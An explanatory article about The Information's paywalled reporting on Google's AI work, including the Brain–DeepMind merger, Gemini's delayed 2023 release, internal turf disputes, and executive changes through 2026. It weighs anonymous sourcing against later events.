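# The Information's reporting on Google DeepMind, Gemini and Google's AI reorganization

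## The publication and Google's two AI labs before March 2023

The Information is a subscription news site that covers technology, business and finance. Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded it in late 2013. Since 2023 it has published many stories about AI work inside Google. They cover the merger of Google's two AI labs into Google DeepMind, the new unit's work on the Gemini models and chatbot, and the disputes that arose during both. Most of the stories are paywalled and rely on unnamed sources. Judging them requires some knowledge of how the site works and of what happened between the two labs before the first Gemini story appeared in March 2023.

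### A site that sells exclusives

Lessin had reported on technology for eight years and had come to find coverage of it repetitive and sensational, according to American Journalism Review's *‘The Information’ Website Launches; Access is Subscription-Only* (2013). She started the site with seven other people and charged $39 a month or $399 a year. In its first month, the site ran a piece on Apple's work in deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI.

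The Information was unusual in charging readers. It ran no advertising, and Digiday's *Why a new tech news site spurns ads for subscriptions* described subscriptions as a tough sell when so much technology news was free. An annual subscription still costs $399. The Information now also sells a Pro tier, at a list price of $999, which adds 12 databases and more than 60 company organization charts. The site has softened its stance on advertising and now offers "brand partnerships" in its menu. Lessin owns the publication herself and has no venture capital behind it. In her letter to readers on The Information, she acknowledges that it sometimes does business deals, such as event sponsorships, with companies it covers, but says these never affect coverage.

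Columbia Journalism Review described a newsroom that encourages fewer, deeper stories, and reported complaints that Lessin was too close to the people she was supposed to cover. The subscription page carries an endorsement from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. But closeness to sources can also help reporters get the exclusives that the publication sells.

Jon Victor and Amir Efrati wrote The Information's main Google AI stories of 2023. Efrati spent nine years at The Wall Street Journal, helped launch The Information and is now its co-executive editor, according to his biography on the site. Erin Woo has since taken over coverage of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. She previously covered social media for The Information and, before that, startups for The New York Times. Many of their stories are labeled "Exclusive", which means the site believes it reported the news first but doesn't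 indicate how good the sourcing is.

### What gets past the paywall

Non-subscribers can read more of some stories than others. For the March 2023 article that introduced the labs' joint project, The Information shows them only a headline, two bylines and a subscribe button. Other articles open with several free paragraphs. Anyone can read the start of *Google's Demis Hassabis Chafes Under New AI Push*, Victor's 2024 profile of Google DeepMind's chief executive, which begins at a staff meeting after a bad few weeks. The Information's topic pages show only two or three sentences of each story.

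The rest reaches readers second-hand. Reuters and Bloomberg often publish a short item within hours, trade sites write longer summaries, and the reporters post their main findings on social media. On January 3, 2023, for example, Reuters relayed The Information's report that Microsoft was preparing a version of its search engine, Bing, with the technology behind ChatGPT. Reuters kept the original's description of its sources, "two people with direct knowledge of the plans". Microsoft unveiled the product five weeks later.

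Summaries are sometimes less careful. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* relayed Victor's profile and credited its claims to "insiders". Readers cannot tell from the summary alone how many insiders there were, or whether one person supplied all of the more striking details.

Repetition also makes a story look better supported than it is, because outlets that only relay a report add no evidence to it. In her letter, Lessin says that the Journal, the Times, Bloomberg and others have "followed" the site's stories thousands of times. "Followed" can mean either that they relayed a story or that they found their own sources for it, and only the second gives readers more evidence that a particular claim about Google is true.

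### "Two people with knowledge of the decision"

If a story reports that Google has cancelled a product, "according to two people with knowledge of the decision", readers can infer that the reporter spoke to at least two people, knows who they are, and that they were in some position to know. Because the reporter knows the sources' identities, some journalists prefer "confidential" to "anonymous", and the guide from the Online News Association's *Confidential sources* project uses "confidential" in its title for the same reason.

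The attribution doesn't specify how the two people learned of the decision or whom they work for. They may have been in the room when executives made it, or they may have heard about it from the same colleague, which would make them closer to one source than two. They may work at Google, have left, or work for a partner or a rival. "Direct knowledge" is a stronger claim than "knowledge", and "familiar with the matter" is weaker than either, though no common standard defines these phrases.

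iMediaEthics' *Does Business Insider have one of the most lax anonymous source policies?* lists what journalism ethicists ordinarily ask a publication to explain about an anonymous source: why it granted anonymity, how the person knows, and whether the person has a motive or agenda. The stock phrase answers only the second question, and vaguely. In company reporting, the missing reason for anonymity matters little, because it is nearly always that employees who talk to the press risk their jobs. It matters more in stories like the one Ashford-Grooms (2025) uses to explain practice at the American broadcaster NPR, in which a woman without legal status asked for anonymity because she feared deportation. For stories about Google, the main problem is the missing motive, because an engineer from one lab who describes the failings of the other may be accurate and still be taking sides.

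The Associated Press accepts unnamed sources for information but not for opinion or speculation, and only when the source is in a position to know. This distinction is useful for stories about Google, where both sorts of claim often appear in the same paragraph. A project's name, a launch date or a departure is information, and later events will usually confirm or disprove it. A claim that an executive felt frustrated, or that two teams distrusted each other, is partly someone's interpretation of other people, and if Google denies it, the dispute may never be settled.

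The Online News Association observes that many newsrooms say in their policies that they rarely use confidential sources, but then use them frequently.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

The two sides in the early stories are Google Brain and DeepMind. Brain began in 2011 as a project inside Google in California, and Jeff Dean, one of the company's first engineers, became its leading figure. Its researchers worked close to Google's products, and their work went into Gmail's sentence completion and Google Search's handling of vague queries. They also helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and nearly every later chatbot.

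Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis recalled that many people then thought the idea was "farfetched science fiction". DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

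Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and did not announce the price. The Information reported at the time that Google had paid more than $500 million and had beaten Facebook to the deal. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by Hal Hodson in The Economist's magazine *1843*, gives the price as $600 million, while *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) gives it as $400 million.

The labs differed in culture as well as location. A former high-ranking engineer told WIRED that Dean "let people do their thing", whereas DeepMind "felt like an army, highly efficient under a single general". That is one person's memory, but it fits the labs' histories. DeepMind had a founder, a mission and, as Smith writes, a largely independent existence, while Brain was a research team inside a very large company.

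The Information reported on resentment between DeepMind and Google Brain years before they merged. Its report dates from around 2018, and non-subscribers can read a summary by the Canadian technology site MobileSyrup. Some developers in Google's other AI groups, including Brain, were unhappy that DeepMind brought in little revenue. Others disliked its "special status" within Alphabet, which let it work on projects that might not yield results for years. DeepMind was supposed to build a video recommendation system for YouTube but never finished it. The report attributed this partly to the time difference between London and California and said that the two also feuded over sharing data. DeepMind objected to a "powered by DeepMind" tag on some Google products it had helped create.

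Most of this reflects how people in California saw things, and MobileSyrup reported the complaints without saying how many people had made them. But figures support the complaint about money. DeepMind's British accounts for 2019 show a loss of roughly £477 million, and that year Alphabet also wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. The lab's defenders could answer that Google had bought it for long-range research and was getting what it paid for.

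### DeepMind's attempt to loosen Google's hold

DeepMind's founders worried about who would control any AGI they built. The Information reported in January 2014 that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of its purchase of DeepMind. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for such a board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis. Hodson, who drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources, found that a contract gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind might create, which went further than the early reports had suggested.

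The founders wanted more than a board. They spent years negotiating for a new legal structure, at one stage something like a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control such a powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021. The Wall Street Journal broke the story that May, also behind a paywall, and many people learned of it through The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The Journal reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

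A DeepMind spokesperson responded to The Verge by praising the partnership with Google, saying that the two had of course explored different structures over the years, and stressing that DeepMind still had operational autonomy. The spokesperson did not deny the report and confirmed on the record that there had been talks. The remaining dispute was over how much DeepMind had lost. Google's replies to later stories often take the same form.

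DeepMind kept enough autonomy to duplicate Brain's work. In the spring of 2022, Google's researchers in California published a paper on PaLM, a very large language model (a system that learns to predict text), within days of DeepMind's paper on a rival model, Chinchilla. Each lab was also developing a chatbot. Google was paying for two separate attempts at much the same thing, and both needed scarce computer chips. Google could tolerate this duplication as long as no competitor had a popular chatbot.

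### From LaMDA to Bard

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. It presented LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public release. Executives refused, saying the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, and the pair left that year to found a chatbot startup, Character.AI. In June 2022 another engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him the next month. By late summer Google was letting small groups of outsiders try LaMDA, but only in a few narrow demonstrations.

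Google was cautious partly because language models state falsehoods fluently, and people trusted Google's answers more than a startup's. The other reason was that search advertising brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue in 2022, and nobody knew how to sell as many advertisements around a chatbot's single reply.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it reached a million users in five days. At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Dean answered that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because its reputation was at risk. On December 21 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had redirected several teams to respond. Fortune (2026) also traces the alarm to fear for the search business. Many retellings describe the code red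 as an order from the top, but Pichai told the Times's podcast *Hard Fork* the following spring that he had not issued one himself and that other people at Google had probably used the words in emails.

About five months after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and its backer Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

Google announced its answer, Bard, on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft showed the new Bing. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and at first only selected testers could use it. Google's advertisement included a false statement generated by Bard, that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on February 8. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

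On March 21, Google opened a waiting list for Bard to the public in the United States and Britain. By then OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, and early reviewers mostly found Bard the weaker product. Pichai did not really dispute this. On *Hard Fork* he compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars, and said Google had better models on the way.

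## The merger and the race to release Gemini, March to December 2023

On March 29, 2023, eight days after Google opened Bard to the public, The Information published *Alphabet's Google and DeepMind Pause Grudges, Join Forces to Chase OpenAI*, by Victor and Efrati. They wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had begun working together on a project called Gemini to match GPT-4. They also wrote that Jacob Devlin, a prominent AI researcher at Google, had resigned after warning Pichai, Dean and other senior managers about how the Bard team was training its model.

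Google soon confirmed the joint project. It merged the labs in April, and Pichai publicly named Gemini at the company's developer conference in May. According to 9to5Google's *Bard reportedly used responses from ChatGPT for training, Google denies*, Victor and Efrati also reported that Google was aiming for a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to equal GPT-4. Google gave no parameter count for its larger Gemini models when it released them, so that detail is still unconfirmed.

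### The ShareGPT allegation

Devlin's warning was about training Bard on conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Training on another chatbot's answers is an easy way to get examples of good replies, but Devlin thought it would make Bard's answers too similar to ChatGPT's. OpenAI's terms of service also barred using its output to develop competing models. Devlin left Google for OpenAI.

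The Information worded the allegation cautiously. In the passage 9to5Google quoted, it reported that Devlin believed the Bard team "appeared to be relying heavily on information from ShareGPT". Efrati was less careful on Twitter, where he wrote that Devlin had warned executives that Bard was "using data from ChatGPT" (reproduced in Thurrott, 2023). The next day's headlines were stronger still, such as Android Authority's *Google accused of ripping off OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023). The Information had attributed the legal objection to "some Google employees", but *Google denies using ChatGPT data to train its Bard AI* (Siegal, 2023) attributed it to Devlin.

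Google spokesperson Chris Pappas told The Verge, "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." When The Verge asked whether Google had ever used ChatGPT data for Bard, Pappas replied, "Unfortunately, all I can share is our statement from yesterday." The Information had already reported, citing one source, that Google stopped using the data after Devlin's warning.

Devlin may have been mistaken about what the team was doing. Or the team may have trained an experimental version on ShareGPT conversations, dropped it when Devlin objected, and released a model that was never trained on them. In that case, both the report and Pappas's present-tense statement would be accurate. Pappas's refusal to discuss the past points slightly toward the second possibility, because a flat denial would have been easier. But spokespeople often refuse to go beyond a prepared statement, even when they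 have nothing to hide.

It is still unclear whether the Bard team used the conversations, how many it used, and whether any public version of Bard was trained on them. Slashdot's *Google Denies Bard Was Trained With ChatGPT Data* (2023) quotes The Verge calling the claim a "thirdhand allegation", which still seems about right. Android Authority also mentioned a marketing agency's screenshots in which Bard described itself as based on OpenAI's GPT-3, and later as based on LaMDA. The screenshots are weak evidence because chatbots often get such facts about themselves wrong.

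### Who wanted the merger

Pichai announced the merger on April 20. In *Google DeepMind*, the company's public recap, he and Hassabis described the new jobs. Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind, in charge of building Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and would lead its most important technical AI projects, starting with a series of "multimodal" models, which handle images and other media as well as text. James Manyika, a senior vice president, took charge of the rest of Google Research.

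Pichai called Dean's new role "elevated", but two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Both descriptions can be true, but in practice Hassabis took charge of the staff. In his note to employees, Hassabis also put Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher, at the head of a new scientific board. Zoubin Ghahramani, from Brain, would report to Kavukcuoglu.

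The official reasons were that AI was progressing faster than ever and that a single team backed by Google's computing resources would move faster and more responsibly. Hassabis added that the labs needed to simplify how they made decisions. Neither man mentioned OpenAI. Three years later, Hassabis told Fortune more bluntly that even Google had lacked the computing power for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

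Hassabis did not get control of how Google released its AI products. The Information called this a mistake in 2024, when Pichai moved the chatbot's team into Google DeepMind.

In March, The Verge and Siegal both described the labs as forced together, although The Information used the phrase "join forces" in its headline. In August, The Information's AI newsletter called the merger a "forced marriage".

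The leaders' later accounts don't fit that description well. WIRED reported that Dean, Hassabis and Manyika took the joint plan to the board themselves. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 conversation transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Dean recalled writing a half-page memo on why it was "silly" to split ideas and computing power between teams. Dean also came up with the name Gemini, Latin for "twins", to replace the placeholder "Titan". He told Google (2024) that the twins were the two labs. Alphabet had begun to draw DeepMind closer before any of this became public. In February 2023 it said it would count the lab under corporate costs instead of "Other Bets", its category for more speculative businesses.

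The joint project does not seem to have been "forced" on the people at the top, though it may have been on many of the people below them, who had no say and then had to agree on whose code and remote-work rules to use. The leaders' accounts also have their own bias. Dean told his story after Gemini had succeeded, to an interviewer who worked at Google DeepMind. His memo, as he described it, argued for a single project, which is not the same as asking for a single lab under Hassabis.

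### The plan for a fall release

Victor published the fullest account of the project on August 15, in *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*. It reported that hundreds of people were working to release Gemini that fall. According to the extract in Slashdot's *How Google is Planning To Beat OpenAI* (2023), a person involved in Gemini's development said it would generate images as well as text, which was news at the time. Google planned to use Gemini in Bard, Docs and Slides, and to charge outside developers for access through its cloud business.

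The Decoder's *Google's next-generation AI model "Gemini" to launch this fall* reports that DeepMind had abandoned its own ChatGPT rival, code-named Goodall, in favor of Gemini. Google's lawyers were closely monitoring the training data, and the team had to remove material from copyrighted books. The model was also accidentally trained on some "offensive" content. The Decoder says this probably led to some retraining, but that seems to be its own inference.

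Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, supported the claim about images that same month, when she told Business Insider that Gemini could draw new pictures of the steps in icing a cake. The Information had described a real ability and a real intention, but the models Google released in December did less than the company had planned. Kavukcuoglu recalled in the 2026 conversation that the original Gemini was "mostly focused on understanding and text output".

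Victor also reported in August that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was helping to train and evaluate the model. Brin had stepped back from daily work in 2019. By November, he was spending four to five days a week with the developers in California, according to a person with knowledge of the situation. He criticized the model and helped teams coordinate. He had no formal power to make decisions, but he and Larry Page together held a controlling stake in Alphabet, so his criticism presumably carried weight. Brin has since confirmed his return, saying at Stanford in December 2025 that he had felt himself "spiraling" in retirement and started going in to work again when the offices reopened.

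On September 14 The Information reported that a small group of companies had an early version of Gemini, citing "three people with direct knowledge of the matter". Reuters' *Google nears release of AI software Gemini* (2023) used the weaker phrase "people familiar with the matter". The testers had a fairly large version but not the largest. One of them thought that data from Google's own products might help Gemini understand what users wanted and make fewer mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Google begins external testing of its GPT-4 competitor "Gemini"*. Bloomberg Law's *Google Nears Release of Gemini AI to Rival OpenAI* (2023) repeated this opinion without mentioning that it came from one tester.

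### The November delay

On November 16, The Information reported that Google had told some cloud customers and business partners not to expect Gemini until the first quarter of 2024, according to two people with direct knowledge. Google had earlier told them they would get it by November. Google said it would not comment on "rumors or speculation".

The Information's *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI* gives more reasons for the delay. Google was still finishing the largest version of Gemini, and a person involved in the work could not say whether it was as good as GPT-4. Another person took the delay to mean Google wanted to improve its consumer products before giving outside developers the model. Google was also wary of putting Gemini into Bard, and an employee said Bard's mistake in its first demonstration still troubled some of the people involved.

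The same article reported that OpenAI was offering some Google researchers annual pay packages that could be worth $10 million or more. Google's advantage was that its researchers had more specialized servers for developing models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told colleagues that Google would keep its lead in computing capacity into 2024 and that OpenAI hoped to catch up with help from Microsoft. The Decoder's *Google delays cloud rollout of its GPT-4 competitor Gemini* reported that Google's head start was now "hardly relevant", nearly the opposite of what Altman had reportedly said.

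### Launch events and the December release

At the start of December, The Information reported that Google had postponed Gemini's public debut to January, citing "two people with knowledge of the decision". Pichai had scrapped events planned for the following week in California, New York and Washington. Li wrote in *Google delays Gemini launch from next week to January* that the Washington event was for politicians and policymakers. Only one of the two sources gave the reason, saying Google had found that Gemini did not reliably handle some non-English queries.

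Li also relayed that Gemini had matched GPT-4 "in some respects". SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly postpones launch of next-gen chatbot Gemini until early next year* (2023) said it had strongly outperformed GPT-4 in private tests. The article's support for this was an August blog post by the research firm SemiAnalysis about how much computing power Google had, which is weak evidence of the model's quality. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told the site that weak support for languages other than English was a good reason to wait. He thought Google had learned from rushing Bard.

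On December 4, The Information added an update to the story. A person with knowledge of the situation said Google was now planning a virtual preview as soon as that week, though cloud customers would still not get the main version until 2024.

The preview came two days later, when Pichai and Hassabis announced three sizes of model in *Introducing Gemini*: Nano, Pro and Ultra. Nano, the smallest, ran on Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone from that day. Pro went into Bard immediately (Hsiao 2023, *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*), and Google opened it to developers and cloud customers on December 13. Ultra, the largest, reached paying subscribers on February 8, 2024, and developers and cloud customers a week later.

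| Report | What The Information reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Release in the fall, with text and image generation | Announcement on December 6; the first models mostly produced text |
| September 14 | Release is near; outside companies are testing a version below the largest | Pro in Bard 12 weeks later |
| November 16 | Cloud customers must wait until the first quarter of 2024 | Pro on December 13, 2023; Ultra on February 15, 2024 |
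| Early December | Events scrapped; public debut moved to January | Public debut on December 6; Ultra on February 8, 2024 |
| December 4 update | Virtual preview as soon as that week; main version for cloud customers in 2024 | Online announcement on December 6; Ultra for cloud customers on February 15, 2024 |

Victor reported the August date correctly, but the plan later changed. Google's representatives had been promising customers access by November, so he was not guessing. Gemini's release on December 6 still fell within astronomical autumn, though Google had clearly hoped to release it earlier.

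If "Gemini" in the November report's opening paragraphs means the whole family, the report was right about Ultra and wrong about Pro. Further down, Victor wrote that "the large Gemini model" was delayed and that outsiders had already tested smaller ones. Few non-subscribers would have known this. *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI to 1Q 2024* (Choy, 2023) relayed the delay for Bloomberg but did not mention model sizes.

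The January forecast is harder to classify. The more likely explanation is that the sources were right about the canceled events and about Ultra, but the story wrongly extended Ultra's delay to all of Gemini. Google may instead have changed its plan in the few days between the original story and the update, but it could hardly have prepared a release across Bard, a phone and its cloud service in that time. Most of the work was probably already done for the canceled events. Outsiders cannot check the sources' claim about the events because Google had not publicized them.

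On launch day Martin Peers, writing for The Information, took credit for being first to report that Ultra would not be out until January at the earliest. The credit was fair, although the December story had originally said this about Gemini as a whole. He also dismissed Pro as comparable to what OpenAI had released a year earlier. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* made a similar comparison, and Google compared Pro with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model. Alphabet's shares fell that day, which Peers took as a sign that investors were unimpressed, but they rose about 5% the next day.

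### Language problems and safety checks

Google's release was consistent with the reported language problem. Bard with Gemini Pro launched only in English, in 170 countries and territories, with Britain and the rest of Europe to follow, according to 9to5Google (2023). This only weakly supports the report, because companies often launch in English first.

Safety testing is not among the reasons for delay in the full November article, or in the free paragraphs and other outlets' accounts of the December one. The sources talked about GPT-4, consumer products and non-English queries. The closest thing to a safety problem in the year's reports was the offensive training data in August, which nobody gave as a reason for a late release. Google itself mentioned safety on December 6, when it said that Ultra still needed "extensive trust and safety checks" and refinements to the model.

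Both explanations may be true. People who worked on the model's quality or dealt with customers might not have known how the safety checks were going, and a company that is late has a motive to cite safety. The trouble with non-English queries could have included unsafe answers, since safeguards developed mainly in English often work less well in other languages. The source told The Information only that the model was unreliable.

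## Disputes between teams and Gemini's recovery, 2024 and 2025

After Gemini came out, The Information's reporters turned from whether Google could release a competitive model to who inside the company decided what. The first big story of this kind grew out of an embarrassment in February 2024, when Google paused Gemini's image generator because it had drawn people of color in historically inaccurate settings.

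### The chatbot moves to Hassabis

At a meeting in early March, Hassabis told his staff that they built Google's underlying AI but other people at the company put it in front of users. Victor's profile of Hassabis for The Information attributes this to one person who heard the remarks. The profile's subtitle describes control as what he most wants and lacks.

Hassabis was right about how Google was organized, since the chatbot's team belonged to the division that ran search and advertising. It is harder to establish whether he resented this. The Decoder told non-subscribers that he had reportedly considered leaving Google before the 2023 merger, and that he complained about staff going to OpenAI and the press coverage of their departures. He had also reorganized his unit to give pure research more weight again. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind's CEO reportedly thinks it'll be tough to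 catch up* (2024) highlighted his remark to a colleague that Google might struggle to match Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment.

Bloomberg separately reported that year on DeepMind's shift from research to products. Two of its sources described growing fatigue, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. Hassabis, on the record, called the work "an interesting learning curve for all of us". Bloomberg's reporting supports Victor's account of strain but not of thoughts of leaving.

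On October 17, 2024, Pichai moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. Pichai (2024) told employees in *The AI opportunity* that the move would improve feedback between the two groups and get new models into the app faster. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had run search and advertising, became Google's chief technologist.

The Information does not seem to have broken this story. Platformer's *Google shuffles the search deck* relied on Miles Kruppa's report in The Wall Street Journal, and Google published Pichai's memo the same day. The Information contributed a column by Peers, who thought the change was overdue. He also wondered whether Raghavan had changed jobs because he was losing Gemini, but offered no evidence. Platformer had heard that people inside Google had long expected the transfer.

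Pichai had now given Hassabis much of the control that Victor's profile said he lacked. That makes the profile look perceptive, but it doesn't prove that Hassabis was unhappy, since Pichai's stated reasons would have justified the move on their own.

In November Victor reported in an exclusive that Gemini was no longer improving at the previous year's rate and that researchers were looking for gains elsewhere, according to one employee involved in the effort. Clarke (2024), in *Google Shifts AI Strategy Amid Gemini Performance Challenges*, described this as Gemini "failing to achieve performance gains", a much stronger claim. Four months later Gemini 2.5 took first place in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers. That result is hard to reconcile with Clarke's version but fits Victor's, because the researchers' other methods may have worked.

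### NotebookLM and the turf disputes

Woo's *Google's AI Efforts Marred by Turf Disputes*, which The Information published in February 2025, is the clearest example of the new kind of story. It is about NotebookLM, a tool that summarizes documents and can turn them into a podcast with two AI hosts. Google Labs, the company's experimental unit, built the tool, which became a hit in the fall of 2024. Pichai publicly praised the "small, dedicated team" behind "an incredibly popular product that has so much promise".

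Woo reported that before the launch, the Labs employees working on NotebookLM clashed with colleagues in Workspace, the division behind Gmail and Docs, according to four people with knowledge of the situation. The four said Workspace employees had argued that NotebookLM would conflict with their plans for existing apps. Only one said Workspace employees had tried to shut it down.

Four sources are a lot for a story like this, and they could have witnessed the argument about overlapping products themselves. The claim that Workspace tried to shut down NotebookLM is weaker, because it has only one source and could mean anything from a formal request to a senior executive to a few people saying in meetings that the project should stop. Woo kept the two claims apart, but a reader who remembers only that "Workspace tried to kill NotebookLM" will think all four sources support it.

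It would also help to know which side the four people were on, because by February 2025 NotebookLM was a success and anyone from Labs had a reason to dwell on the obstacles. Workspace's objection was also reasonable. It was adding AI to Docs and could ask why another team was building a separate document tool, when Google had only recently stopped paying two labs to build rival language models.

Pichai's praise left out the objections Woo reported, but it doesn't contradict her account, because a small team can build a good product while a larger one objects. Platformer had also given a happier account, describing NotebookLM as an old-fashioned Google project that began with curiosity about what people needed. The free paragraphs of Woo's story include no response from Google.

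The news aggregator Techmeme listed the story as *Sources describe disputes at Google between Google Labs and Workspace* and noted that it also described a dispute between Google Cloud and DeepMind over the pace of launches. Techmeme didn't specify which of the two wanted to launch faster.

NotebookLM continued after the dispute, and in July 2026 the Workspace team itself announced the product's new name in Google's *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026). It remains a separate tool, though Google plans for it to do more across its other services. About 30 million people and 600,000 organizations use it, according to figures from Josh Woodward, head of Google Labs, in The Decoder's *Google rebrands NotebookLM as Gemini Notebook*.

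### A bigger DeepMind and a new head for the chatbot

In March 2025 The Information published an organization chart of Google DeepMind. Woo's introductory article described the unit as "in a near constant state of flux". Hassabis had taken over the Gemini chatbot, research teams from other parts of Google, and the AI Studio team, which makes software for outside developers who use Gemini. The chart shows 24 people running the unit, while the site's earlier chart of Google had named nine people under Hassabis.

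The Information put the unit's staff at about 5,600, up from 2,500 two years before. Some of that growth came from teams that Hassabis absorbed rather than from hiring. The site gave the same two figures in the March and September 8 versions of the chart, so it probably didn't recount in between.

On April 2, 2025, Google replaced Sissie Hsiao, who had run the chatbot since it was called Bard, with Woodward. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor broke the story from internal memos. His article, *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* (2025), quoted Hassabis telling staff that the change would "sharpen our focus on the next evolution of the Gemini app". Hassabis, Hsiao and Woodward declined to comment, but a Google spokesperson confirmed the change to Reuters, whose *Google Gemini executive Sissie Hsiao to step down* (2025) credited Semafor with the first report. The Information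 ran a short item without the "Exclusive" label.

Woodward, who had overseen NotebookLM's launch, kept his job at Labs while also running Google's main chatbot. Albergotti read the appointment as a sign that products had become as important as the underlying models. It also shows how much Hassabis's position had changed, since he announced it himself a year after telling his staff that other people were in charge of getting Google's AI to users.

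### Kavukcuoglu, the "fixer"

Semafor was also first to report the promotion of Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer. On June 11, 2025, Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, cited another memo in reporting that Pichai was making Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect for the whole company, to get Google's models into its products faster. He would report to Pichai, keep his post under Hassabis and move from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

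That summer The Information published a profile of Kavukcuoglu, *How Google's New AI Architect Plans to Spread Gemini Everywhere*. Woo interviewed nine current and former Google employees who had worked with him directly. That is better sourcing than "people with knowledge of the situation", because readers know the nine formed their opinions by working with him.

Woo began her article in The Information by reporting that Sergey Brin messaged Kavukcuoglu when Brin wanted more AI chips for a team, or wanted the unit to hire a researcher or move an employee to another department. She called Kavukcuoglu the "indispensable fixer" for Google's models, said he also managed the unit's big egos, and credited him with helping to oversee Gemini's rise from also-ran to the top of the industry's rankings. She attributed the account of his role as fixer to the nine interviews but did not separately attribute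 the detail about Brin.

If the detail is right, it helps explain how the unit worked, because whoever allocates scarce AI chips largely decides which research happens. Brin had no formal power over Gemini in 2023, but he apparently got his way by asking Kavukcuoglu, who did. It is less clear whether Kavukcuoglu could refuse one of Alphabet's controlling shareholders, or how often Hassabis, his other boss, took part in these decisions.

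Later events mostly support the profile. Hassabis told Fortune in February 2026 that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", as Lichtenberg reported. When Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, two people told Semafor that Hassabis had already been handing him day-to-day control of Gemini (*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*).

According to the profile's subtitle, Kavukcuoglu also had to fend off "talent raids from Meta". On July 22, 2025, The Information had reported exclusively that Meta had hired three more Google DeepMind researchers, Tianhe Yu, Cosmo Du and Weiyue Wang. They had worked on the version of Gemini that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

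### Noam Shazeer's return

In August 2024 Google made a deal with Character.AI, Noam Shazeer's chatbot startup, officially to license its technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Google paid about $2.7 billion, citing people with knowledge of the deal, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius*. Shibu's *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee* relayed the Journal's report that the main purpose was to rehire Shazeer. He made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal and returned as a vice president. Brin played a key part in his return, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

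In November 2025, The Information put the Journal's figure in the headline of an exclusive by Sylvia Varnham O'Regan and Woo. Shazeer had argued with colleagues on Google's internal forums about transgender identity, the war in Gaza and other subjects, and Google had deleted some of his posts. That spring, in reply to a post about supporting transgender and nonbinary colleagues, he wrote, "I do not believe that humans have an attribute called gender."

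O'Regan and Woo quoted this from a copy of the post that The Information had viewed, so the wording doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The word "inflammatory" in the headline is the site's own judgment. The deletions suggest that Google was willing to apply its forum rules to one of its most expensive employees, at least up to a point. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

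### Gemini 3 and the alarm at OpenAI

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Woo reported that it beat its predecessor on all the major benchmarks, and Bloomberg's *Google, the Sleeping Giant in Global AI Race, Now ‘Fully Awake’* (2025) described immediate praise for its reasoning and coding. The Gemini chatbot had reached 650 million monthly users in October, according to Fortune (2025). Alphabet's shares rose about 65% in 2025.

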